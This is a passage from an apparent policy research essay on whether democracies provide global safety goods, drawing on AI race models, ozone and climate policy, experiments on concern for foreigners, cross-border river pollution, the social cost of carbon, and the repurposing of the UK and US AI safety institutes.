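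A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it loses half of its own 2 percent growth and its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. It will therefore slow down alone only if the monthly risk is above 1 percent. Between 0.5 and 1 percent, racing and pacing are both stable, and the firms could get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Above 1 percent, only pacing is stable.

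Even when the danger is high, the leading firm may keep racing if safety is already far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, firms hold back only if new systems become visible soon enough, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the laboratories could reveal new systems sooner.

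Impatience also makes restraint harder when the danger grows during a race, which is another reason to worry about leaders who look no further than the next election. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the two thresholds would fall from 0.5 and 1 percent to 0.1 and 0.2 percent, because racing would bring little extra growth. The laboratories in Gan's model, however, responded to more safety spending by racing harder. This may be partly because they compete for a single prize, which gives them a strong incentive to win, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously.

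Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted some of the harm to society. A government that depends on millions of voters has more reason than a company to count that harm, so it might slow down when its own companies would not.

### The ozone precedent

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known case of a democracy protecting the whole world out of self-interest. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that 183 nations had ratified it and that global emissions of these chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. In the mid-1970s, the United States accounted for almost half of the world's use of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. It later pushed hard for the agreement, which the Senate approved unanimously.

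Sunstein argues that the United States acted on ozone after comparing only its domestic costs and benefits. The main benefit was to Americans' health, and it was estimated to be worth far more than the cost. Citing the economist Scott Barrett, Sunstein adds that the United States would have gained by taking the required steps even if no other country had. By contrast, Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and The New York Times* (2019) describes ozone as a problem in which each state's cuts benefit the world but bring that state a net loss. If Sunstein is right, this was not true of the United States, so it had no reason to wait for others.

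Climate change looked different to American officials. Prominent analyses of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases found that it would cost the United States far more than it was worth to Americans, in some cases even if every party complied. The Senate opposed it by 95 votes to 0. Sunstein uses these estimates only to explain what the government did, without endorsing them. Magraw (2008) replies that Sunstein underestimates how much broader the climate problem is, since many more activities cause it and the remedies have to go much further.

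Other democracies saw their interests differently. Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Both countries have large winning coalitions, so coalition size alone cannot explain why they took opposite positions. Posner and Sunstein (2008) stress in *Global Warming and Social Justice* that the costs and benefits of a climate agreement vary greatly between countries, and that a carbon tax of $70 a ton would be especially expensive for the United States.

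Some AI safety measures resemble ozone protection. Testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding their weights cost little compared with the harm a catastrophe would do to Americans, so the United States has reason to do both even if other countries don't. Slowing AI development is more like cutting greenhouse gases, because AI has uses throughout the economy and delay could mean giving up a lot of income and medical progress. Ozone-depleting chemicals were also easier to give up because American companies led the search for substitutes, whereas a country that pauses AI development has no obvious substitute for the more capable systems it forgoes.

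### Democracies as partners

When a safety measure is too expensive for one country, democracies may be able to provide it together. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff's *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002) links voters' control over their leaders to cooperation on trade agreements. If accountability to voters makes leaders better partners beyond trade, it could help democracies share the cost of global safety.

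Trade agreements are an easier case, however. The countries that sign one can keep its benefits from those that don't, which makes the agreement a club good. They can also raise tariffs again to punish a partner that breaks its promises. But a country that refuses to help pay for global safety still gets the protection, and the others can't take it away without endangering themselves.

*The Political Survival of Global Environmental Public Goods* (de Jager, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tests selectorate theory using states' voluntary support for the United Nations Environment Programme in 2018. Among 148 states, those with larger winning coalitions were more likely to give money, but the relationship lost statistical significance once de Jager controlled for wealth, growth and other differences. Coalition size also did not significantly predict which states joined the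 programme's advisory committee.

Among the 72 contributing states, those with larger coalitions gave more per person, and this result remained highly significant with the same controls. This is modest evidence that democracies contribute more to global public goods than autocracies, because it covers one organisation in one year and excludes states that gave nothing. It does not show whether democracies contribute enough.

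## Whether voters care about harm to foreigners

Democratic leaders have no electoral reason to neglect foreigners if enough of their voters want people abroad to be safe. Surveys and experiments show that most people favour their compatriots but still give foreigners' welfare considerable weight, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice. They seem to give it much less weight in wartime, and even in peacetime their concern may not affect how they vote.

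### Dividing $1,000 between two strangers

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, mostly by telephone, in 2020 and early 2021. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable amount in local currency, between two strangers with the same standard of living, one from their own country and the other from anywhere in the world.

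On average across countries, people gave $375 to the stranger from anywhere and $625 to the compatriot. Cappelen and colleagues use a logarithm to model the idea that an extra dollar matters less the more money someone has. Under that model, a person who divides the money this way gives a foreigner 60 percent of the weight they give a compatriot.

However, respondents could not keep any of the money. Someone unwilling to give away their own money could still split it equally, so the answers show how people rank foreigners against compatriots but not what they would give up to help either group.

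Interviewers asked half of the respondents what they thought was morally right instead of what they would do. Across all survey questions, including some about relatives and neighbours, this raised the more distant person's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people who favour those closer to them apparently believe that doing so is right.

People who gave more to the foreign stranger were also more willing for their government to help the poor abroad, though this pattern held mainly in rich countries. Splitting the money equally with the foreigner, rather than giving nothing, was associated with 0.17 points more support for such help on a four-point scale. But even the respondents who were most even-handed overall tended to agree that their government should focus on the poor at home. This fits Goldsmith's view that voters give their government no mandate for altruism abroad.

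If living in a democracy made people care more about foreigners, large-coalition governments would have another reason to provide global safety. Cappelen and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing people of different ages in countries that became more or less democratic at different times. A lifetime at the top of a 10-point democracy scale was associated with giving the foreign stranger about $30 more than a lifetime at the bottom. After controlling for gender, income, education and city living, the difference fell to $21 and was no longer statistically significant.

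Cappelen and colleagues also compared migrants who live in the same country but grew up under different governments, using a sample of 2,741 people. Those from more democratic countries were fairer to strangers within the country, but not significantly more generous to foreigners. The researchers reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents, who seemed to have mixed up the two recipients, and the links with democracy lose significance without that correction. Democracy may make people more even-handed towards fellow citizens, but these results give little evidence that it makes them care more about foreigners.

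### Giving up something for a foreigner

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which players could help others at their own expense. In December 2018, 18,411 people played 12 rounds of an online prisoner's dilemma, with a different partner each round. Both players started each round with 10 units, each worth 2.5 minutes' pay at the average wage, and could pass any number to the other, who received double. If both passed everything, they both doubled their money, but each player earned more by keeping everything, whatever the other did.

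On average, players passed on about 41 percent of their units. In all 42 nations, they gave more to compatriots than to foreigners and people of unstated nationality. The difference was fairly small, at 0.22 standard deviations, but statistically significant in 39 of the nations.

Neither the rule of law nor the effectiveness of government predicted the size of the difference. It was 0.23 standard deviations in the United States, 0.38 in China, 0.34 in Australia and 0.11 in Pakistan.

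Part of the difference may reflect trust rather than concern, since players expected compatriots to pass on more, and this expectation was linked to favouring them. Most people played for hypothetical money, but that probably matters little, because Romano and colleagues randomly assigned some players in Brazil, India and Poland to play for real money, and these players favoured compatriots just as much.

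In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) used real payments in all their experiments, which they ran in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. They sorted people by "global consciousness", which includes identifying with all humanity and being open to other cultures. The table shows the results of a prisoner's dilemma with 4,925 participants, in which each player had about $1 to divide.

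| Player's global consciousness | Share passed to a compatriot | Share passed to a foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.8% | 44.8% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| High | 58.7% | 56.0% |

Even the least globally minded players gave foreigners 88 percent as much as they gave compatriots. The split in the Gallup survey was far less equal, probably because every dollar for a foreigner in the survey was a dollar less for a compatriot, whereas players in the game gave their own money. A global safety good is more like the game in this respect, because it protects compatriots and foreigners together. But a player who gives away 45 cents might not accept a $100 tax increase for the same purpose.

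Attitudes also vary far more within nations than between them. In Romano and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of favouritism was 1.25 among people in the same nation and 0.13 between nations. Women and better-educated people favoured compatriots less, and Liu and colleagues cite another analysis of the data in which conservatives favoured compatriots more than liberals did. A leader needs the support of a particular coalition rather than the average citizen, so the weight a government gives to foreigners could change after an election even if the coalition stays the same size.

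### Killing foreign civilians to save soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a choice in which protecting foreigners would lead to American deaths. They surveyed a representative sample in July 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Truthout reports a sample of 620 people for the survey results that Sagan and Valentino summarized in a newspaper.

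Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to Tehran, which would likely kill 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Approval of the bombing was about 60 percent whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

This would have been hard to predict from Americans' views of a past bombing. In another 2015 poll, which Sagan commissioned, only 46 percent of Americans said the atomic bombing of Japan had been right. That question did not make people choose between foreign civilians and American soldiers.

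With 2 million deaths, the bomb kills 100 civilians for every soldier it saves. Someone who decided only by weighing lives would approve only if they valued an Iranian civilian's life at less than 1 percent of an American soldier's. With 100,000 deaths, the threshold is 20 percent. If respondents had decided this way, everyone who valued a civilian's life at between 1 and 20 percent of a soldier's would have approved of the smaller bombing and rejected the larger one. Support hardly changed, so either almost nobody falls in that range or, more plausibly, most people decided on other grounds.

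Retribution was probably one motive. Respondents who valued it were more likely to support dropping the bomb, and a large majority of supporters said that the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, suggests that hostility to Iran may explain part of the result. Americans might value the lives of people in a country they did not regard as an enemy more highly.

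Some people evidently also back a president's wartime decision even when they would have chosen differently. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reports that fewer than half of respondents preferred the strike that would kill 2 million people, but just over 59 percent would support a president who ordered it. The same loyalty might help a president who accepted risks to Americans to spare foreigners, but the survey did not test that.

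Sagan reported in a talk that support for the bomb stayed strong even when respondents could choose diplomacy (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). A scholar who had been running replications of the Iran study argues that Sagan and Valentino are wrong about what Americans think (*Americans "Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians"?*, Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019). The gap between approval and preference supports at least part of this objection. The survey is good evidence that voters would let a president kill many foreigners in a war, but weaker evidence that most voters want this.

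### What a small weight could buy

These studies put foreigners in very different positions, which is probably why their results look so far apart.

| Study | What helping foreigners costs | Who the foreigners are | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | Money that would go to a compatriot | Strangers from anywhere | They get $375 of $1,000 |
| Romano and colleagues | At most 25 minutes' wages per round | Unknown players | They get slightly less than compatriots |
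| Sagan and Valentino | The lives of 20,000 American soldiers | Civilians in an enemy country | About 60 percent approve of killing 2 million |

Funding global safety is usually more like Romano and colleagues' game than the war, because voters give up money and most of the people they protect are not enemies. But if voters see a safety measure as a concession to a dangerous rival, they may react more as they did to Iran. The same public could therefore support publishing a method for testing AI models but oppose a pause that might let a rival catch up.

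None of the studies measures the weight used in the earlier model of national spending, which is how much a foreigner's safety counts compared with a supporter's own. In that model, a weight of 1 percent raised the larger democracy's spending by 77 percent. A weight of 3 percent would more than triple it, from $10 billion to about $33 billion. The Gallup survey implies that people care about foreigners 60 percent as much as about compatriots. If they also cared about compatriots as much as about themselves, the weight would be 60 percent and spending would reach about $470 billion.

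At a weight of 3 percent, each supporter would give up about $2.30 to make every person abroad $1 better off. Someone who gives a single foreigner 45 cents in an experiment might not agree to this, because people don't necessarily give more when more people would benefit. Similarly, support for the bomb did not fall when the number of deaths rose twentyfold. A voter might be willing to pay the same amount to protect a million foreigners as to protect billions.

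### From concern to votes

Voters who sincerely care about foreigners may still choose a candidate who would do less to protect them, because candidates also differ on many other issues. Suppose a voter would pay $20 a year to make people abroad safer, and only one candidate promises to improve their safety. If the other candidate's economic policies are worth $300 a year more to her, she will vote for that candidate.

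Her concern could still matter in a close election. Suppose voters' views of the candidates on all other issues are spread evenly, from a $300 advantage for one to a $300 advantage for the other. A promise worth $20 to every voter would then change about 1 vote in 30. But if the programme also costs each voter $20 in tax, the promise wins no votes. Voters who have never heard of it won't respond in either case.

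Voters may even have a reason to elect someone who cares less about a public good than they do. *Cross-border externalities and cooperation among representative democracies* (2017) models countries that elect policymakers to bargain over a public good. Cooperation makes these policymakers take account of effects abroad, but also leads strategic voters to choose a policymaker who cares less about the good.

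Suppose two countries can build a $10 billion safety system worth $12 billion to each country's voters. If their leaders share the gain equally, each country pays $5 billion. If one country instead elects a leader who thinks the system is worth only $6 billion, and the two leaders equally split the gain they see, her country pays $2 billion and the other pays $8 billion. Her voters get the same system for $3 billion less. But if both countries elect leaders who value it at only $4 billion, the leaders see no gain to share, so neither country builds it.

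Harstad includes this kind of strategic voting among the domestic political forces that can make international cooperation difficult, but argues that carefully designed treaties can make use of these forces.

Kocher, Tan and Yu (2014), in *Providing global public goods*, used a laboratory experiment with 126 students in Munich to test how elections affect generosity. They divided the students into societies of nine, each with three groups of three. In every period, each student received 20 points and could contribute to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among all nine. Each point contributed therefore returned one sixth of a point to the contributor, half a point to the contributor's group, and 1.5 points to the whole society.

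In some societies, everyone decided for themselves how many points to contribute. In the others, each group of three elected one of its members every three periods to decide what all three would contribute. Delegation raised average contributions over 18 periods from 9.6 percent of people's points to 48.3 percent.

The version that Kocher, Tan and Yu published in 2018 reports that unequal contributions across groups cut efficiency by almost 50 percent. The comparison is with what would happen if delegates were entirely selfish, so this does not contradict the earlier result. A selfish delegate would contribute nothing and make the other two members contribute everything, for an average contribution of 66.7 percent. Few did this, and about 85 percent of delegates' decisions required equal contributions from all three members.

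A delegate who cared equally about everyone in her own group, and not at all about the other groups, would contribute nothing, because her group gets back only half of each point she contributes. Most delegates contributed something, but average contributions fell from about 60 percent at the start of the experiment to about 35 percent at the end.

Elections probably contributed to the decline. In the first election, 19 of the 24 groups chose the member who had contributed most in an earlier part of the experiment. In later elections, sitting delegates generally had an advantage, but that advantage was smaller the more their group had contributed relative to other groups. Delegates also tended to cut contributions after a period in which their group had given more than average.

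This decline matters more for global safety than the initial benefit of having delegates. A delegate stops members of a group from free riding on each other. Governments can already do this within countries by taxing their citizens, but nobody can stop governments from free riding on each other. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, people elected a single delegate to decide for everyone, and the public good was fully provided. The nearest equivalent for global safety would be an elected world government.

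*Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game* (İriş, 2015) reports an experiment with a game that looks more like preventing a catastrophe, in which four teams could suffer losses if their total contributions fell below a threshold. Teams contributed slightly less when they had delegates chosen by secret vote, even though each delegate shared the team's earnings equally with the other members.

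## How democracies have handled harms that fall abroad

Voters' concern for foreigners matters for global safety only if it changes what their governments do. Researchers can test this with harms that cross borders, by comparing how the same government treats a danger to its own citizens and a similar danger to outsiders. Rivers are especially useful because they carry pollution only downstream. A town just upstream of a border saves money by dumping untreated sewage, and most of the sewage flows into another country.

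### Pollution and dams upstream of a border

Hilary Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) compares pollution in international and domestic rivers, using data from a United Nations monitoring programme. Her results suggest that free riding may substantially increase pollution in rivers that countries share. *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap, 2026) cites her finding that pollution is 40 percent higher where rivers leave a country.

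However, the estimates depend on whether Sigman allows for lasting differences between countries. If upstream countries happen to pollute all their rivers heavily, they may be careless about everyone, not just their neighbours. The monitoring data could also understate the problem somewhat. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, points out that upstream governments have a reason to report their cleaner water, and downstream governments their dirtier water.

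Sigman tested whether countries that trade more with each other keep their shared rivers cleaner. A downstream country might want to pay its upstream neighbour to treat sewage, but voters could object to giving money to a foreign government, so it might offer better trade terms instead, which would be less obvious. Across 73 monitoring stations, she found some evidence that pollution was lower where trade was heavier, especially outside the European Union, but the effect was small. She has also noted that EU members seem to cooperate over rivers better than most countries. They are democracies, but they also share laws and a court, so democracy may not be the reason.

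Dams raise a similar problem because they can reduce a river's flow, change its temperature and block its fish for everyone downstream. Suppose a dam costs $300 million to build, provides $500 million worth of electricity and irrigation, and does $300 million of damage downstream. If all of this happens in one country, that country loses $100 million overall, but if the damage falls abroad, the country that builds the dam gains $200 million.

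In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) mapped 4,594 large dams in 381 river basins and found that dams are more common upstream of foreign countries. They controlled for how many dams each country builds in general and how well each river suits dams, so they come close to comparing how one government treats different stretches of river. In some of their estimates, the effect is weaker right next to the border, where the neighbour may share benefits such as flood control.

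Olmstead and Sigman think governments are more likely to approve a dam when some of the harm falls on another country, though they do not think governments look for sites where a dam will hurt foreigners. They also found some evidence that water treaties and international financing reduce the problem, but countries that sign a treaty may have been more willing to cooperate anyway.

The dam study covers governments of every kind, so it supports the view that governments neglect harm abroad but does not show whether democracies neglect it less. Bernauer and Kuhn (2010) address that question using water pollution in Europe between 1970 and 2003. For much of that period, the continent had both democratic and communist governments. They ask whether there is an environmental version of the "Kantian peace", the idea that democracies that trade with each other and belong to the same treaties rarely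 fight. They look at democracy, trade, supranational institutions, strict domestic environmental policy and international environmental commitments.

Bernauer and Kuhn examined whether democracy, trade and treaties reduce the pollution that countries send downstream. Some of these did, but the results varied with the type of pollution and with how the study defined harm to a neighbour. Bernauer and Kuhn conclude that governments still have reason to free ride, and that these factors do not easily make them behave decently. Many European democracies also traded heavily and belonged to the same organisations, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from democracy itself.

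### When Brazil moved its county borders

Molly Lipscomb and Mushfiq Mobarak used the splitting of Brazilian counties to study what happens when people lose their vote over the government upstream. Splits were frequent, and the number of counties grew from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. Each county elects a mayor every four years, and its government can fine polluters, ban some of the dirtiest practices and decide whether people may build homes without sewers near a river.

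Suppose a county stretches 20 kilometres down a river, with a large town at the 15-kilometre mark. If the mayor allows a settlement without sewers at the 8-kilometre mark, it pollutes the town's water, and voters there may turn against her. If the county then splits at the 10-kilometre mark, the settlement still pollutes the town's water, but the town is now in a different county and its residents can no longer vote against her.

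Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, tested whether river pollution rises after borders change, using 5,989 sets of measurements from 372 pairs of monitoring stations. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down waste in the water, which rises when sewage enters a river. Because the stations stayed in place while the borders moved, the researchers could compare pollution at the same places before and after the change.

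River pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for every kilometre closer to the border where the river left the county. Each additional border the river crossed raised pollution by about another 3 percent. A typical county split added one border and cut the distance from a monitoring station to the exit border from 6 to 3 kilometres, which together raised pollution by about 9 percent. That increase could make a river unfit for recreation, though Lipscomb and Mobarak doubt that the average voter would notice.

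Counties choose whether to split, and the ones that do may be growing faster and becoming more polluted anyway, so Lipscomb and Mobarak also compared splits that moved the border a long way with splits that moved it only a little. They did not find the same pattern in the years before each split, or in pollution linked to soil erosion, which comes from farmland over a wide area and which a mayor cannot easily shift within the county.

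The pollution may have increased because mayors allowed more settlement along the part of the river that had become their county's downstream end. In satellite images, night-time lights grew slightly faster there after a split, but the extra growth was only about 0.04 percent of average brightness. The evidence that pollution climbs most steeply right at the border is also statistically weak.

This is the cleanest available test of the selectorate argument about outsiders because little changes when a county splits except that people downstream lose their vote in the upstream county. In the international studies, a government might neglect people across the border because its voters feel less sympathy for foreigners, because the two countries are rivals, or because foreigners can't vote. In Brazil, the people downstream are still Brazilians and nobody upstream has a new reason to dislike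 them, so sympathy and rivalry probably stay much the same. The loss of the vote is therefore the most likely explanation for the extra pollution.

The test covers harm across county borders within Brazil. Brazil's federal and state governments set minimum environmental standards for every county, but no authority can do the same for sovereign countries. Voters also tend to care more about compatriots than about foreigners, as the experiments with money showed. Both differences suggest that outsiders would fare worse across a national border. But a national government has diplomats and can bargain with its neighbour in ways a small county may not be able to.

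Brazil has responded by setting up river basin committees, in which upstream and downstream counties negotiate along with water users and other levels of government. Pollution rose by 2.1 percent for each kilometre closer to the border where the river leaves the county if there was no committee, and by 0.3 percent if there was one. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, since only 339 of the 5,989 observations came from places with a working committee, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

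American states behave in much the same way. Grant and Langpap compared the last 50 miles of a river before it leaves a state with stretches further inside. They used monitoring sites that the government had chosen at random, so states could not hide dirty water by testing elsewhere. Water quality was 3.5 percent worse near the exit. States' actions differed more, with oversight of polluting firms 38 percent weaker there and use of conservation programmes 9 percent lower.

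Local environmental groups, many of which work on both sides of a border, made up for 6 to 40 percent of the shortfall, depending on the measure. People who care about outsiders can therefore do some of what a government neglects, though here most of the shortfall remained.

The damage in Brazil and the United States looks much smaller than the 40 percent increase at national borders. A shared national government may explain part of the difference, but the studies use different methods and measures of water quality, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

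Unelected officials can also neglect people downstream. Grant and Langpap cite research from China in which pollution at provincial borders fell after reforms made upstream officials more accountable for it. Chinese officials answer to their superiors, not voters, but if those superiors judge them only on conditions in their own province, they have the same reason as a Brazilian mayor to let pollution flow out of it. The river studies are therefore good evidence that elected governments do too little for outsiders, but not that autocracies do better.

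### What a ton of carbon costs, and to whom

American regulators have had to decide openly whether to count harm to people abroad, whereas a river study has to infer how much a government cares about outsiders from where it allows pollution. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage caused by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, through effects such as floods, droughts and wildfires. Agencies have used it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Lisa Friedman of *The New York Times* reports that the Biden administration relied on it to tighten limits on emissions from cars, power plants, factories and refineries.

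Estimates of the harm from carbon emissions depend heavily on whose losses count, and US administrations have disagreed about whether to include losses abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric* describes the early changes. In 2003, the George W. Bush administration told agencies to consider only costs and benefits inside the United States. In 2009, the Obama administration began using a social cost of carbon that counted damage worldwide, because carbon dioxide affects the whole planet. The first Trump administration went back to counting only domestic damage, which cut the figure to between about $1 and $7 a ton, depending on how heavily agencies discounted future harm. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage.

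Under Obama and Biden, the figure ranged from $42 to $190 a ton, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. Both figures include harm worldwide, so the increase came from other changes in the calculation. The table applies the different values to an imaginary rule that costs $2 billion and prevents 50 million tons of emissions.

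| Damage that agencies count | Value per ton | Climate benefit of the rule | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, lowest figure under Obama and Biden | $42 | $2.1 billion | Barely |
| Worldwide, highest figure | $190 | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| United States only, first Trump administration | $7 at most | $350 million at most | No |
| None | $0 | $0 | No |

If the government counted only the effects on Americans, it would therefore not adopt a rule that is clearly worthwhile for the world. The earlier model of national spending predicts this choice for a leader who gives foreigners no weight.

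A government may count worldwide damage out of self-interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* gives two such reasons for the United States to do so. Harm in other countries can spread to people in the United States, and American cuts may persuade other governments to make cuts of their own. Suppose the United States spends $30 to prevent a ton of emissions that would do Americans $7 of harm, for a net loss of $23. If other countries respond by cutting five more tons, Americans avoid another $35 of harm and end up $12 ahead. People who prefer to count only domestic damage doubt that other countries would respond fully.

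The second Trump administration did more than return to a domestic figure. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly requires it, and then to count only domestic effects unless the law requires otherwise. In the guidance, dated 5 May 2025 and quoted by Argus Media, the White House expected agencies to need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of cases. The guidance revoked the figure of $190 a ton, according to Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025).

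The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon applied the new approach. When it proposed in June 2025 to repeal carbon limits for power plants, it assigned no value to the resulting climate damage, according to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025). The agency has since repealed those limits, a decision the Union of Concerned Scientists condemns in *Cruel Disregard for People's Health*. In February 2026 it also repealed its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the basis for its climate rules. In October 2026 the administration announced that it would rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, according to *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026).

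At a value of zero, the government ignores climate damage to Americans as well as to foreigners. It has also stopped counting some benefits that go almost entirely to people in the United States, including voters. In January 2026, the EPA issued an air pollution rule without putting a dollar value on the health gains from less ozone and fine dust. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) describes this as a major break with precedent.

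Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026, estimates that ending the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles will cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years. The EPA expects the repeal to save them money. If the Resources for the Future estimate is right, the repeal hurts Americans themselves, so foreigners' lack of a vote cannot explain it. That would fit the earlier finding that a country may spend far less on safety than its own residents' lives would justify.

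Coalition size can't explain the changes in the rule either. An American president needed roughly as many supporters in 2025 as in 2009, yet the official value of preventing a ton of emissions fell from tens of dollars to a few dollars, rose to $190 and then fell, in most cases, to nothing. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House. It seems to matter a lot which voters belong to the winning coalition, and perhaps which industries support it. A democracy can count the whole world's losses, as the United States did for years, but the next government can easily reverse that decision.

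The history of the social cost of carbon supports the claim that democracies provide less global safety than the world needs, at least when they count only domestic damage. It can't show whether democracies provide more global safety than autocracies do, because it covers only one country, which has been a democracy throughout.

### Climate promises and emissions

In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries' contributions to limiting climate change between 1990 and 2004. They expected democracies to contribute more than autocracies, citing selectorate theory among other work. They accepted that voters and politicians may care less about global problems than national ones, but saw no reason for this to weaken democracies' efforts more than autocracies'.

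Bättig and Bernauer measured what governments promised separately from what happened to emissions. Their commitment index runs from 0 to 1. A country scores higher if it ratified the United Nations climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, and did so quickly, and if it submitted its climate reports and paid its contributions on time. The table shows some countries' scores and how their emissions changed.

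| Country | Commitment score | Average yearly change in greenhouse gas emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| Japan | 0.65 | +0.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |
| Iran | 0.45 | +3.9% |

Norway promised a lot while its emissions grew, and North Korea promised much less while its emissions fell. The United States scored slightly lower than China on commitment, so the pattern is not a simple division between democracies and autocracies.

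Bättig and Bernauer found that, across all the countries they studied, democracies made stronger climate commitments, even after accounting for income, trade, exposure to climate change and earlier emissions. Moving from China's level of political rights to Canada's was associated with a 19 percent higher commitment score. The result held when they excluded the richest tenth of countries, most of which are highly democratic, so the greater wealth of democracies does not fully explain it.

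The results for emissions were much less clear. Democracies had somewhat lower carbon dioxide emissions per person than otherwise similar autocracies, but their emissions did not grow significantly more slowly. Bättig and Bernauer consider the growth rate the better test because it shows whether a country made an effort after climate change became an international issue. Democracies did significantly worse on an index of emissions relative to income, although fossil fuel production largely drives that result.

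The gap between promises and emissions was also wider in democracies and in rich countries. Ratifying a treaty or filing a report takes little money or effort, and voters can learn about it at once. Cutting emissions takes years and may raise the price of driving or heating. Bättig and Bernauer note that politicians often respond to public demand for environmental protection but give too little thought to carrying it out, hoping voters won't find out soon enough to punish them.

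Transport seems to account for some of the gap. In the 107 countries with data, transport emissions grew faster in more democratic countries, though the result was only weakly significant. Emissions from electricity and heating showed no clear relationship with democracy. A government can regulate a few hundred power stations without most people noticing, while limits on car use affect millions of voters directly.

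These results do not fit the common view that democracies keep their international promises better than autocracies. Bättig and Bernauer cite research that supports this view for human rights and monetary policy. They suggest that competition for office might make politicians afraid to promise more than they can deliver, or might encourage ambitious promises that distracted voters never check. The evidence from climate policy favours the second effect.

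Two other findings bear on why governments might act alone. Small countries did no worse than large ones at limiting the growth of their emissions, although free riding should tempt them more. Countries predicted to have larger changes in temperature and rainfall did not make greater efforts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a country's own stake will move its government to act, because the predictions don't measure how much harm the changes will do.

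Bättig and Bernauer were still fairly optimistic about democracies in the long run. In a survey of about 40 countries, people in democracies were more worried about climate change, even after accounting for income, and environmental groups such as Greenpeace had more members in democracies. Democracies also did more environmental research, which could make emissions cuts cheaper. The American reversals of 2025 and 2026 show that these advantages don't guarantee steady progress.

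The evidence on climate policy suggests that democracies make stronger commitments than autocracies, but it does not clearly show that they achieve better results. The evidence on contributions to the United Nations Environment Programme is similarly mixed. Both kinds of government fell short of what the world needed, which Bättig and Bernauer blame partly on free riding and on politicians' preference for benefits that arrive soon.

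Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether democracies emit more or less carbon dioxide than other countries, partly because they used different years and measures. Later research on political systems and climate policy has not settled the question.

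## What democracies have done about AI risks beyond their borders

Most of the promises governments have made each other about AI safety are voluntary. Governments show concern for people abroad mainly through the tasks they give their own institutes, the declarations they sign and the research they help to publish. The United States matters far more than any other democracy because it has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China has about 15 percent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites these estimates in its summary of a report by a United Nations scientific panel.

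### How two safety institutes changed their purpose

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests the most capable AI models for dangers. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025 and gave them a more national purpose.

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes that threaten British citizens. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. He said any government's main job is to keep its own citizens safe, though he also promised to protect the citizens of Britain's allies.

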